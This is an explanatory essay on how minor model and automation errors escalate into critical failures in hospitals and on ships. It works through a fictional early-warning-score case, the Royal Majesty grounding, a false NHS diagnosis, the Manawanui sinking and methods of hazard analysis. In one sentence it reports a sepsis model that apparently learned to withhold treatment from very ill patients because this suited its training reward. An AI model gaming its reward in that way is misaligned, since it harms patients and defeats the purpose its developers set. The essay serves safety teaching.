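# How Small AI Errors Become Critical Failures: Transparency, Human Oversight and System Behaviour in Healthcare and Shipping

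## How models, displays and people form one system

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to score how ill patients are, read scans and recognise sepsis. Shipping companies use it to spot other vessels, plan routes and steer. In most of these uses, a person is responsible for catching the software's errors. Some accidents begin with an error that this person could easily have corrected if the screen had shown it clearly or there had been time to look. Many accident researchers treat such an event as a failure of the whole system, meaning the model, its display, the people who work with it and the organisation that sets their duties. Testing the model alone can miss the weakness because it lies in how these parts work together.

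### A score that is one point too low

In an invented case, a general ward runs a model that estimates how ill each patient is from pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and other observations. It uses the scale of NEWS2, the early warning score that the UK's Royal College of Physicians publishes. At 22:00 a man recovering from pneumonia should score 5, but the model gives him 4. The screen at the nurses' station shows "low risk" on a green background, without the score. The nurse on duty has twelve patients and attends to the two shown in red. The ward checks low-risk patients every six hours, so the nurse next sees the man at 04:00 and finds him barely conscious with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The night team takes him to intensive care.

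The man is fictional, but his case uses the thresholds in the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017). A total of 5 requires a check at least every hour and an urgent assessment, while a total of 1 to 4 requires a check every four to six hours. The missing point therefore delayed the next check from 23:00 to 04:00. The green label also hid how close he was to the urgent threshold. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) puts every total from 0 to 4 under "low" clinical risk, so a display that copies this band shows a patient who scores 4 the same way as one who scores 0. For totals of 1 to 4, the College also has a registered nurse decide whether to check more often, and a nurse who saw a 4 might have done so.

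The 4 is a *model error*, an output that is wrong for the case at hand, whether or not anyone acts on it. It is also a *minor error*, one that would cause little or no harm if somebody noticed and corrected it during normal work. The man's collapse is a *critical failure*, an outcome that involves or comes close to death, serious injury, loss of a vessel or comparable damage. The nurse is the *operator*, the person who uses or supervises the AI system. Other operators include radiologists, officers of the watch on a ship's bridge, and supervisors in a *remote operations centre*, a place on shore from which people supervise or steer ships.

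The size of a model error is a poor guide to the harm it does. If the model had given a 1 instead of a 2, nothing would have changed, because both scores fall in the same band. A 6 instead of a 7 would have left the patient without continuous monitoring, which is essential from 7 upward under the Royal College of Physicians' *Additional guidance*. The harm depends as much on the ward as on the score. The 4 in place of a 5 caused a five-hour delay on the general ward. In an intensive care unit, where monitors track pulse and blood pressure continuously and a nurse has one or two patients, the same error might have caused a delay of a few minutes.

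*Human oversight* means that a person can notice a wrong output or action and stop or correct it in time. Having a nurse on duty does not by itself ensure this. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson takes three conditions from Jens Rasmussen's work: people must have the information to detect that something is wrong, get it while they can still prevent the loss, and have some means of acting. The nurse could have called a doctor at any moment, but had no information that would have prompted the call.

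The *catch rate* measures oversight as the share of a model's errors that the operator notices and corrects. Suppose a model is 98 per cent accurate, so it gets 20 of every 1,000 scores wrong. At a catch rate of 90 per cent, 2 of those errors go uncorrected. If a vaguer display lowers the catch rate to 50 per cent, 10 go uncorrected, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

### What a model puts out, and why some of it is wrong

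A decision-support model turns measurements into a number, such as a score or an estimated probability that a patient will deteriorate within a day. The developer or the hospital then chooses thresholds that sort the number into categories and attaches an instruction to each, such as checking the patient hourly or calling a doctor. On a ship, the instruction might be to alter course.

Some error is unavoidable in this task. If 100 patients have identical readings at 22:00 and 8 of them will deteriorate by morning, the model receives the same input for all 100 and gives the same output. An output of "low risk" is wrong for 8 patients, and "high risk" is wrong for 92. A stronger model, or one that also has blood tests and earlier readings, can split the group further, but no model can make fewer than 8 errors per 100 among patients its data do not distinguish. An estimate of "8 per cent" would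 be correct for the group as a whole, which is a reason to keep the estimate on the screen.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, reports that face recognition software used in 15 police deployments in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. This means 91.3 per cent of its alarms were false. Police who want to miss nobody have to set the threshold low and accept the false alarms. Similarly, a ward that calls for urgent assessment at a score of 3 instead of 5 will miss fewer patients but have more false alarms, which leaves its nurses less time for each call.

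Other errors come from gaps in what developers know or can specify. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) gives the example of rare diseases, which models diagnose poorly because medicine itself knows little about them. He also describes a gap between what people want from the software and the specification developers work from. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) describe a case that fits. A model for managing sepsis did well in its developers' evaluation, but critics then pointed out that it had seemingly learned not to treat very ill patients. This policy suited the reward used in training but would be unacceptable in a clinic. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) concludes that we should expect models to fail and examine the measures meant to contain the failure.

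### Broken parts and unsafe combinations

A component failure occurs when one part does not meet its specification, as when a sensor sticks or a pump stops. A system failure occurs when the whole system produces an unacceptable outcome, whether or not any part has broken. On the ward, it is hard to name a broken part. An occasional error of one point was within the accuracy that the model's maker had stated, the display showed what its designer had chosen to show, and the nurse kept to the schedule. The collapse came from *emergent behaviour*, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and which nobody can predict from any one part alone.

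The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the oldest of the main accounts of such accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, names two properties that make a system vulnerable. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand, for example because the parts share connections or the instruments give only indirect information. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly or quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can stand in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants have both properties, as do marine transport and hospitals, according to the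 entry.

Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island, and three of them had happened before. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. AHRQ PSNet's review of Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* applies the theory to medicine. Many healthcare organisations are complex in his sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled, because tight coupling arises where a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun, as in the treatment of sepsis. On the invented ward, the score also set the time of the next check automatically.

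Perrow called these events system accidents and considered them "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Component failure accidents are far more common. The entry does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Similarly, an untested model or an unstaffed ward may be enough to explain an accident involving AI.

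Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, which people have to maintain through control. In the engineering sense she uses, control means limiting what each part may do and getting feedback on whether the limits hold. It covers procedures, staffing and regulation as well as devices, and accidents happen when it is inadequate. In a real case she describes, a patient did not get a drug before an operation. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and nobody mentioned that this operation, which was new to the hospital, required it. The usual conversation between physician and nurse did not cover the drug. The electronic record did not specify who should give it, and did not make it easy to see that no one had. Everyone thought someone else was doing it. A conventional inquiry would have named the nurse's omission as the root cause. The same thing happened three times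 before investigators looked at the system as a whole.

Leveson also argues that reliability and safety are different. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert. Dobbe, who applies her work to AI, also adopts her observation that accidents often occur when the controller's picture of a process does not match the process itself. The nurse believed the patient was low risk, and everything the nurse did was right for such a patient. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for such mismatches before a system goes into use.

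Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, begins with work that goes well. Rules never fit working conditions exactly, so people adjust. Sujan and colleagues found that intensive care nurses sometimes give a drug before a doctor has prescribed it and seek the prescription afterwards, depending on the drug's risk and the urgency. This breaks the protocol but helps the unit run smoothly. Such adjustments are approximate, and the variation in any one is rarely large enough to cause harm or count as a failure, but occasionally several coincide and amplify one another. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small repeated pushes that make a structure swing until it breaks.

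In Hollnagel's terms, the ward staff would be relying on habits that work on almost every night. An assistant counts breaths for fifteen seconds and multiplies by four, the nurse scans colours instead of opening twelve charts, and the night doctor waits for a call instead of walking round. On this night, the rough count lowered the score, the colour hid how close the score was to the threshold, and no doctor came by. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, a summary of Hollnagel's method, adds that the consequences may spread through tight couplings, a point his account shares with Perrow's.

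### Where the accounts disagree

Researchers disagree about whether an accident must begin with a failure. In Perrow's account it does, though the failure is often small. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that working parts can also interact unsafely, and Hollnagel holds that ordinary variation is enough to cause an accident. An AI model that errs within its stated accuracy fits their views better than Perrow's, since no part of it has failed.

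Perrow also concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some systems with catastrophic potential, because every added safeguard makes them more complex. Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy adds complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and colleagues argue that engineers can also remove a hazard, loosen a coupling or fit an interlock, and that lifeboats save people even if nobody has foreseen why the ship would sink. The ward example supports their argument, since showing the number beside the colour would add almost no complexity, and checking every three hours would loosen the coupling, though it would take more nursing time.

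Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, is more hopeful, because they run dangerous technology with few accidents. Dietterich argues that people and AI must together become such an organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where they cannot. A police officer in a gunfight, for example, has no way to check a face-recognition alarm from a body camera. Dulac and colleagues doubt that the research shows how to make tightly coupled systems safe. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Dietterich's restriction holds even if they are right, and it applies to a nurse with twelve patients as much as to the police officer.

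Leveson disagrees more sharply with Hollnagel. Hollnagel holds that success and failure come about in much the same way, so an investigator should first understand how the work normally goes well. Leveson finds this claim too vague to be useful and thinks that people learn the wrong lesson from repeated success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient because of a design flaw and a change in how operators worked. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Hollnagel calls his approach complementary to the conventional study of failures. The ward example supports both views. An investigator would have to watch ordinary nights to learn that nurses read the colours and leave the charts closed, but after a hundred nights without incident might well conclude that this was safe.

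### "Emergent abilities" are something else

Writers on AI also use "emergent" for abilities that appear in large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, as the models get bigger. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces this use to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Some of these jumps become steady improvement when researchers use a more continuous measure of success. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for systems that can be described in a new and simpler way at a higher level, as fluid dynamics describes a fluid without tracking every molecule.

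That debate concerns what happens inside one model. A paper chart with the same green band and six-hour round could also produce the ward's emergent behaviour, so the behaviour does not depend on a large model or on any machine learning.

### Transparency, explanation and accuracy

*Transparency* is how far the operator can tell what the system is doing, on what data, in which mode and with what uncertainty. An *explanation* is a reason the system gives for a particular output, in a form such as a highlighted region of a scan or a sentence of text. The MHRA, the UK regulator, and its US and Canadian counterparts define transparency more broadly. In their *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), it is the degree to which relevant audiences, including patients, get clear and appropriate information about a device, from its intended use to its performance. Explainability,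 the degree to which a person can understand how the device reached its result, is one aspect of transparency.

Accuracy and transparency are separate properties. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists both accurate but opaque systems and inaccurate but transparent ones as undesirable. On the ward, the green label would have been accurate but opaque if 4 had been the man's correct score. The score was wrong, but a screen that read "4, one point below urgent, breathing rate from a 15-second count" would have given the nurse something to check. The explanation "low risk because breathing and blood pressure are normal" may correctly describe how the model arrived at 4, but it might have made the nurse more confident in the wrong score.

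### What supervision does to the supervisor

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A nurse who raises an insulin dose because the software recommends it, despite contrary signs at the bedside, makes an error of commission. On the invented ward, no one looked because no alarm sounded, so the nurse's error was one of omission. The two errors need different remedies because an operator can question wrong advice but has nothing to question when the machine gives no warning.

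Warnings may not be enough to stop people relying too much on automation. Sujan and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers were trained and specifically instructed on the limits of a self-driving car. Within a week they were spending most of their time on their phones or reading. In breast screening, experiments have shown that a computer aid can make radiologists perform worse on certain difficult cases that the software classifies wrongly. Sujan and colleagues conclude that a model's reliability figures alone are not enough to predict what will happen when a clinician faces a wrong output.

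*Situation awareness* is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation erodes it, with examples from process plants and flight decks. People who control a plant by hand keep a running set of predictions and decisions about it in their heads. This picture takes time to build, so some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over control. A person who only watches the automatic system lacks this picture and has to act on minimal information in an emergency. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The automatic system may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

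When ship's crews or clinicians lose track of a situation, they have often lost track of what the automation is doing. *Mode confusion* is an operator's false belief about which mode an automated system is in. A watch officer who thinks the autopilot is following the planned track, when it is only holding a compass heading, will not expect the current to carry the ship sideways. Such misunderstandings matter most during a *handover*, when control passes from the automated system to a person or back. Sujan and colleagues discuss a future insulin pump that adjusts its own dose in intensive care. Its designers must decide when the pump should hand over control, to whom, with what information and through what channel. If the pump sounds an alarm only after it has lost control of the patient's blood sugar, the nurse has to step in late and without knowing what led up to the problem. An earlier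 warning, with a record of past doses and a forecast, gives the nurse time to understand the situation.

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation can weaken the skills operators need when they have to take over. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be inexperienced. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than average. They also have to judge whether the computer is deciding well, although the company installed it because it decides better than they do. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The same could happen on a ward where new nurses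 have never worked out a score by hand. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that wasn't possible. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

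## Reconstructing how a small fault became an accident

The ward case is fictional, so every step in it was in plain view. After a real accident, an investigator has only the damage, the surviving records and people's memories, and has to work back from these to the fault that started it. The work begins with a list, in order of time, that covers five things:

1. the first fault, meaning the earliest output, part or setting that was wrong for the situation
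2. what the display showed at each point, including indicators that nobody noticed
3. what each person believed
4. what each person did, or left undone, because of that belief
5. which check could have broken the chain at that point, and why it failed to

A reconstruction needs to record what the screen displayed separately from what the user believed, because the two call for different remedies. If a nurse read the right number but misjudged it, a clearer screen would not help, as it would if a green label had misled her.

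The investigator next does a link-removal test. They replace one link in the list with something that could reasonably have happened, leave the rest unchanged and ask whether the harm would still have followed. On the ward, the nurse would have come back at 23:00 if the score had been 5. A more experienced nurse would probably have made little difference, because the label would still have been green. The replacement has to be specific. "If the nurse had been more careful" is too vague to test because it leaves open what the nurse would have looked at.

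### The loose cable on the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is detailed enough for a reader to check almost every step from the initial fault to the grounding.

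The bridge used conventional automation, not AI. Its satellite receiver, designed in the 1980s, and its autopilot both followed fixed rules. The case is still useful because it involves a wrong output, a display that hid it and officers whose job was to catch it. A trained model could replace the receiver without changing much else in this case.

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the instruments and found them in order. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with the Loran-C position, which comes from an older system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna came loose from its connector. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:12. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at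 least twice. The NTSB could not establish what separated it from the connector.

Investigators dated the fault using a device that logged the GPS's course and speed. At 12:52 the device began to print courses of 197 and 000 degrees, while the ship's separate course recorder showed a heading of 333 degrees. After the GPS lost its signal for the last time, the device printed the same two courses and a speed of 12.7 knots all the way to Boston.

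Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate drifts from the true position if wind or current pushes the ship sideways. The receiver marked the change with one second of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" in very small type. It still showed the coordinates in the same size and format as before. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch normally sat. It had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

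The receiver's data stream carried a flag that marked the positions as invalid, but the autopilot, made by another manufacturer, did not check it. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimates, and the radar map showed the ship on its planned track. The receiver's designers had assumed that other equipment would read the flag, while the autopilot's designers had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blanks or a frozen position. The NTSB held that the autopilot's maker should have used the flag, but also found that the industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal dead reckoning.

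The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched however far the ship drifted.

An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship 17 miles off its track over about 33 and a half hours, an average of about half a knot. By the ship's rota, nine watches passed in that time. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so each plot agreed with the map. As far as the NTSB could tell, the Loran-C was working throughout. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, they would have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB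 concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles to the west-southwest. The ship was off course by about the same distance and in much the same direction, so the AR buoy appeared on radar where he expected the BA buoy. He told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy and that he had detected it on radar, but he did not mention that he hadn't seen it. The master did not ask whether he had seen the buoy.

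The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but he took no action. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The next buoy, BB, never appeared, but when the master asked about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The master checked the chart and the radar map, which both relied on the same GPS data, and left the bridge at about 22:10. A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The ship grounded at 22:25.

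Another safeguard, the depth alarm, was effectively disabled. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but on this voyage it was still at zero, the setting they used in port to stop it sounding.

### Removing one link at a time

The NTSB itself judged what would have happened with a continuous alarm, a comparison of receivers, regular Loran-C checks, a longer radar range or the usual depth setting. The other answers in the table are inferences from its evidence.

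| Link | Replacement | Would the ship still have grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| The antenna cable comes loose | A protected cable stays connected | No |
| The receiver chirps for one second | An alarm sounds until someone silences it | Almost certainly not: the officers would have learned of the fault soon after leaving Bermuda |
| The autopilot does not check the "invalid" flag | It checks the flag and marks the position as an estimate on every display | Probably not: the ship would still have drifted, but with a visible warning |
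| The position alarm compares two estimates from the same compass and speed log | It compares the GPS with the Loran-C | Probably not |
| Officers plot GPS positions every hour | They plot GPS positions every 30 minutes | Yes |
| Officers plot GPS positions only | They check each one against the Loran-C | Probably not |
| The depth alarm is at zero | It is at 3 metres | Probably not: the second officer might have had 40 minutes' warning |
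| The radar stays on the 6-mile range after the red lights | The second officer switches to 12 miles | Probably not: Nantucket would have appeared on the screen |
| The second officer reports a buoy he has not seen | He reports that it is missing | Uncertain: the master might have checked the Loran-C, but he trusted the map too |

The row on half-hourly plots shows why the test is useful. A company circular told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but the master asked for hourly plots. More frequent plots from the same receiver would only have put more marks on the planned track, though an investigator looking for broken rules would have put the hourly plots near the top of the list.

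Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C, on the other hand, could have revealed the error very early. Drifting off course at half a knot, the ship would have been 2 miles off after four hours, twice the difference the navigator considered normal near Bermuda. An officer who made the comparison on the first evening would have had more than a day to correct the course.

The test helps in choosing a remedy, but it does not single out one cause, because several replacements would probably have saved the ship. Protecting the cable prevents only accidents that start with that cable, whereas a continuous alarm covers any lasting loss of satellite signals, from any cause. A comparison with an independent receiver would also reveal a GPS that gave wrong positions without switching modes.

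Some answers also have stronger evidence than others. After the accident, tests at the manufacturer confirmed that a separated cable made the receiver send dead-reckoned positions, but nobody can rerun the conversation between the master and the second officer. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the rows about equipment and write "uncertain" where the answer depends on what a person would have decided.

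### A false diagnosis in London

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. Nolan (2025), who saw his records, gives the fullest account in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An entry from around that time, labelled as written by an AI tool called Annie, left out the tonsillitis and recorded chest pain and probable angina. It also listed type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses. The address on the document was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

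The first fault was a glaring model error. The tool, made by Anima Health, suggests a summary and codes for each incoming document, and a member of staff has to review them before filing. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), said that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version by accident. The invitation presumably followed from the false diagnosis. The next day, at a routine blood test, a nurse asked the man about his diabetes, and together they found the entry.

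If Noble's account is right, the link to remove under the link-removal test is the one at which the software let an uncorrected draft into the record after someone had begun to correct it. The usual remedies would miss this link. A more prominent warning about AI errors would have changed nothing, because the reviewer had already noticed this one. Anima Health's *Release notes v1.3.12* (2023) had given such a warning about another use of the tool, telling users that summaries of patients' consultation requests could contain false information and should be compared with the original report. A more alert reviewer would not necessarily have helped either. A final screen showing the text about to be filed, with the diagnoses in large type, would have given the reviewer another chance to correct the draft.

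The harm was limited to a worrying letter and some time spent sorting out the record. It would have become serious if a clinician had treated the man based on the entry without asking him first, as an emergency team might have done if he were unconscious. Medicines that lower blood sugar can be dangerous for someone who does not have diabetes. A nurse prevented this by asking the patient a question, which he was able to answer. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know that something was wrong.

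Errors about medicines do reach patient records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England about a different kind of tool, which listens to consultations and writes the notes. One such tool recorded a drug with a similar name to the one prescribed. Patients were often the ones who noticed these errors, too.

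### HMNZS *Manawanui*: an autopilot that did its job

The loss of HMNZS *Manawanui* only just fits this procedure, because no machine produced a wrong output. On 5 October 2024 the New Zealand navy ship was surveying near a reef off the Samoan island of Upolu. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage recorder. At 18:11 the ship turned to a heading of 340 degrees, towards land, and at about 18:13 it went into autopilot, which held that heading. At 18:14:47 the officer of the watch tried to turn right with the thruster controls, which had no effect because they steered the ship only in manual mode.

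The officer increased the power and told the supervising officer that there was no steering to starboard. He then ordered full power astern, but the thrusters kept pushing the ship forward, and it sped up from about 6 knots to nearly 11. It struck the reef at 18:17:59, a little over three minutes after the first attempt to turn. Almost ten minutes later, someone on the bridge asked about taking the ship out of "auto", and control returned within seconds. By then the ship was stuck fast, and it sank the next day. All 75 people on board got off safely. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that it was the first ship New Zealand's navy had lost at sea since the Second World War.

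The Court found no evidence of a steering or control failure, so the entry for the first fault has to describe mode confusion. The ship was heading for a reef on autopilot while an officer thought he was steering by hand. A more accurate autopilot would have held the same course. The entry for the display should include an electronic chart alarm that began to sound at 18:15:20 and that nobody commented on.

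The entry for the missed check is the most useful. The crew believed that the thrusters had failed, and the bridge had emergency cards for that. The first step on the cards was to switch from autopilot to manual control. Following the cards would have restored the steering even though the diagnosis was wrong. The Court counted the failure to follow them among the direct causes.

The New Zealand Defence Force's Court used a method close to the link-removal test. It defined a direct cause as something "but for which the accident would not have occurred", a contributing factor as something that made the accident more likely, and an aggravating factor as something that made the outcome worse. The Court considered looking for a "root cause", a single source of all the other causes, but decided against it because it thought that in a complex system this would draw attention to one or two causes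 and away from how the factors interacted.

The middle category is useful because some real weaknesses fail the "but for" test. The navy had no complete procedures for planning this kind of survey, but the Court concluded that having them might not have changed the outcome, because the survey's planner lacked the qualifications and experience for the role. A qualified planner would also have had no complete procedures to follow. If two weaknesses can each make the other's removal useless, the investigator should consider what would have happened with both removed. Removing them one at a time would rule out each as a cause, and Leveson and Hollnagel argue that simple causal chains miss this kind of interaction.

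### How reconstructions go wrong

Many reconstructions stop too early, at "human error". *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (New Zealand Defence Force, 2024) attributed the loss to a series of human errors that left the autopilot on. This was accurate, and the interim inquiry had already identified some contributing factors, but a reader might have concluded that the navy needed more careful officers. *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (New Zealand Defence Force, 2025) announced twelve further factors, including training, supervision, risk management and haste. The supervising officer had not completed all the training on the ship's thrusters, and neither he nor the commanding officer held the required endorsement for that ship. The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45,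 and the Court found no evidence that the navy had ever cleared it for survey work. The navy can act on each of these problems before the next voyage.

Noble also called the London case a one-off human error. The NHS worker who spoke to Nolan replied that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both statements may be true, but the second is more useful to a medical practice, which cannot eliminate distraction but can change its software and the reviewer's workload.

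A good way to get past "human error" is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same. On the *Royal Majesty*, three officers and a master all failed to notice the letters on the receiver. Replacing any one of them would probably have made no difference, which points to problems with the display, the alarm and the training. The answer can also implicate an individual. The second officer told the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not, which most officers would not do. The NTSB included his inaction in its statement of probable cause, alongside the bridge's design and the company's training.

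Hindsight bias causes a different kind of mistake. People who know how events ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. To an investigator who knows the ship's true track, every light and buoy that night looks like a warning. The second officer's map showed the ship in the traffic lanes, where the buoys flash yellow, so a yellow light fitted what he believed. High red lights and a missing buoy did not fit, and these are the cues he can fairly be expected to have followed up.

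The NTSB judged one missed clue by what the second officer knew at the time. At about 20:42, a fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship at a position near the *Royal Majesty*'s true one. In hindsight, the call was a clear sign that the ship was in the wrong place. But the position was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, the call did not sound urgent, and Portuguese conversation came between the transmissions. The NTSB considered it reasonable that he had not responded.

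The crew had seen the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver many times before, during signal losses that usually lasted a few minutes. Those losses also made the radar map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The officers had come to rely on the alarm, which did not sound on this voyage. The list should therefore record their belief as "no alarm, so the GPS is working". An investigator can guard against hindsight by filling in the beliefs before adding the true position, and by asking how often each cue had appeared on voyages that ended safely.

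Hindsight can also distort the link-removal test, because investigators can easily assume that people would have noticed anything they were shown. Investigators can partly guard against this by showing the same displays to officers or nurses who do not know the outcome and observing what they do.

The last mistake is to call a fault minor only because many steps separate it from the accident. Most of the ten or so entries in the *Royal Majesty* list are checks that failed for a shared reason, so the grounding was less of a coincidence than the length of the list suggests. The hourly plots, the radar map and the position alarm all depended on the same dead reckoning, and because of the map, the chief officer believed he had found the right buoy. Hours passed between the fault and the grounding, but few of the safeguards were independent. Five independent checks that each miss one fault in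 ten would all miss the same fault only once in 100,000 times, whereas five checks that use the same wrong position will all miss it. The NTSB described the loss of the antenna connection as a single-point failure, one that can disable the system by itself.

Whether a fault is minor depends on what happens when someone notices it in the ordinary course of work. The best evidence is what happened on earlier occasions, which a ship's logs, a hospital's near-miss reports or an incident database may record. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had often dealt with short GPS failures by switching the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned, so a loss of signal that they noticed was a minor fault. The false diagnosis in London was wrong in almost every detail, but it was also minor because a reviewer could have corrected it before filing. Forgetting that the autopilot is on may do no harm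 in the open ocean, where there is time to find out why the ship will not turn. The same mistake was not minor half a mile from a reef, where there were about three minutes to correct it.

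## Finding where errors can spread before a system is used

Before a hospital installs a warning score or a shipping company fits a new autopilot, its staff have to work out which minor errors could grow into critical failures. Unlike accident investigators, they have no known outcome to work back from, so they have to rely on the design and on the way people do the job. Engineers have several methods of hazard analysis for this, and the method they choose affects which errors they find.

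### What a list of failures leaves out

Hospitals have published many such analyses in radiotherapy, where the usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 per cent of 62 studies used FMEA. A team lists the steps of a process and writes down how each could fail. It then scores each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

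On the invented ward, a team might list "score one point too low" as a failure. On scales of 1 to 10, the team might rate its likelihood 5, its severity 3 (because most such errors change nothing) and its difficulty of detection 4, which multiply to 60. Several of the radiotherapy teams counted a failure as high risk only above 100, so this one would probably get no further attention. The green label and the six-hour interval would not be on the list, since both work as the hospital intended.

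Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can cover people's work as well as equipment, but its weakness is that the team considers one failure at a time. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that analysing a system in separate parts is sound only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as together and do not affect one another through feedback.

They describe several accidents in which every part worked as specified. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers closed, as it should in flight. Assuming the reversers had opened as usual, the pilots applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

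In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. An engineer who tested the device would have found nothing wrong with it, but it disabled cars on a ferry because the ferry moved them while their engines were off. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks could pull the disabled cars ashore.

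### Losses, hazards and who controls what

Leveson and Thomas teach a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's view of safety as a control problem. Analysts start with the outcomes they want to prevent and work down towards the causes.

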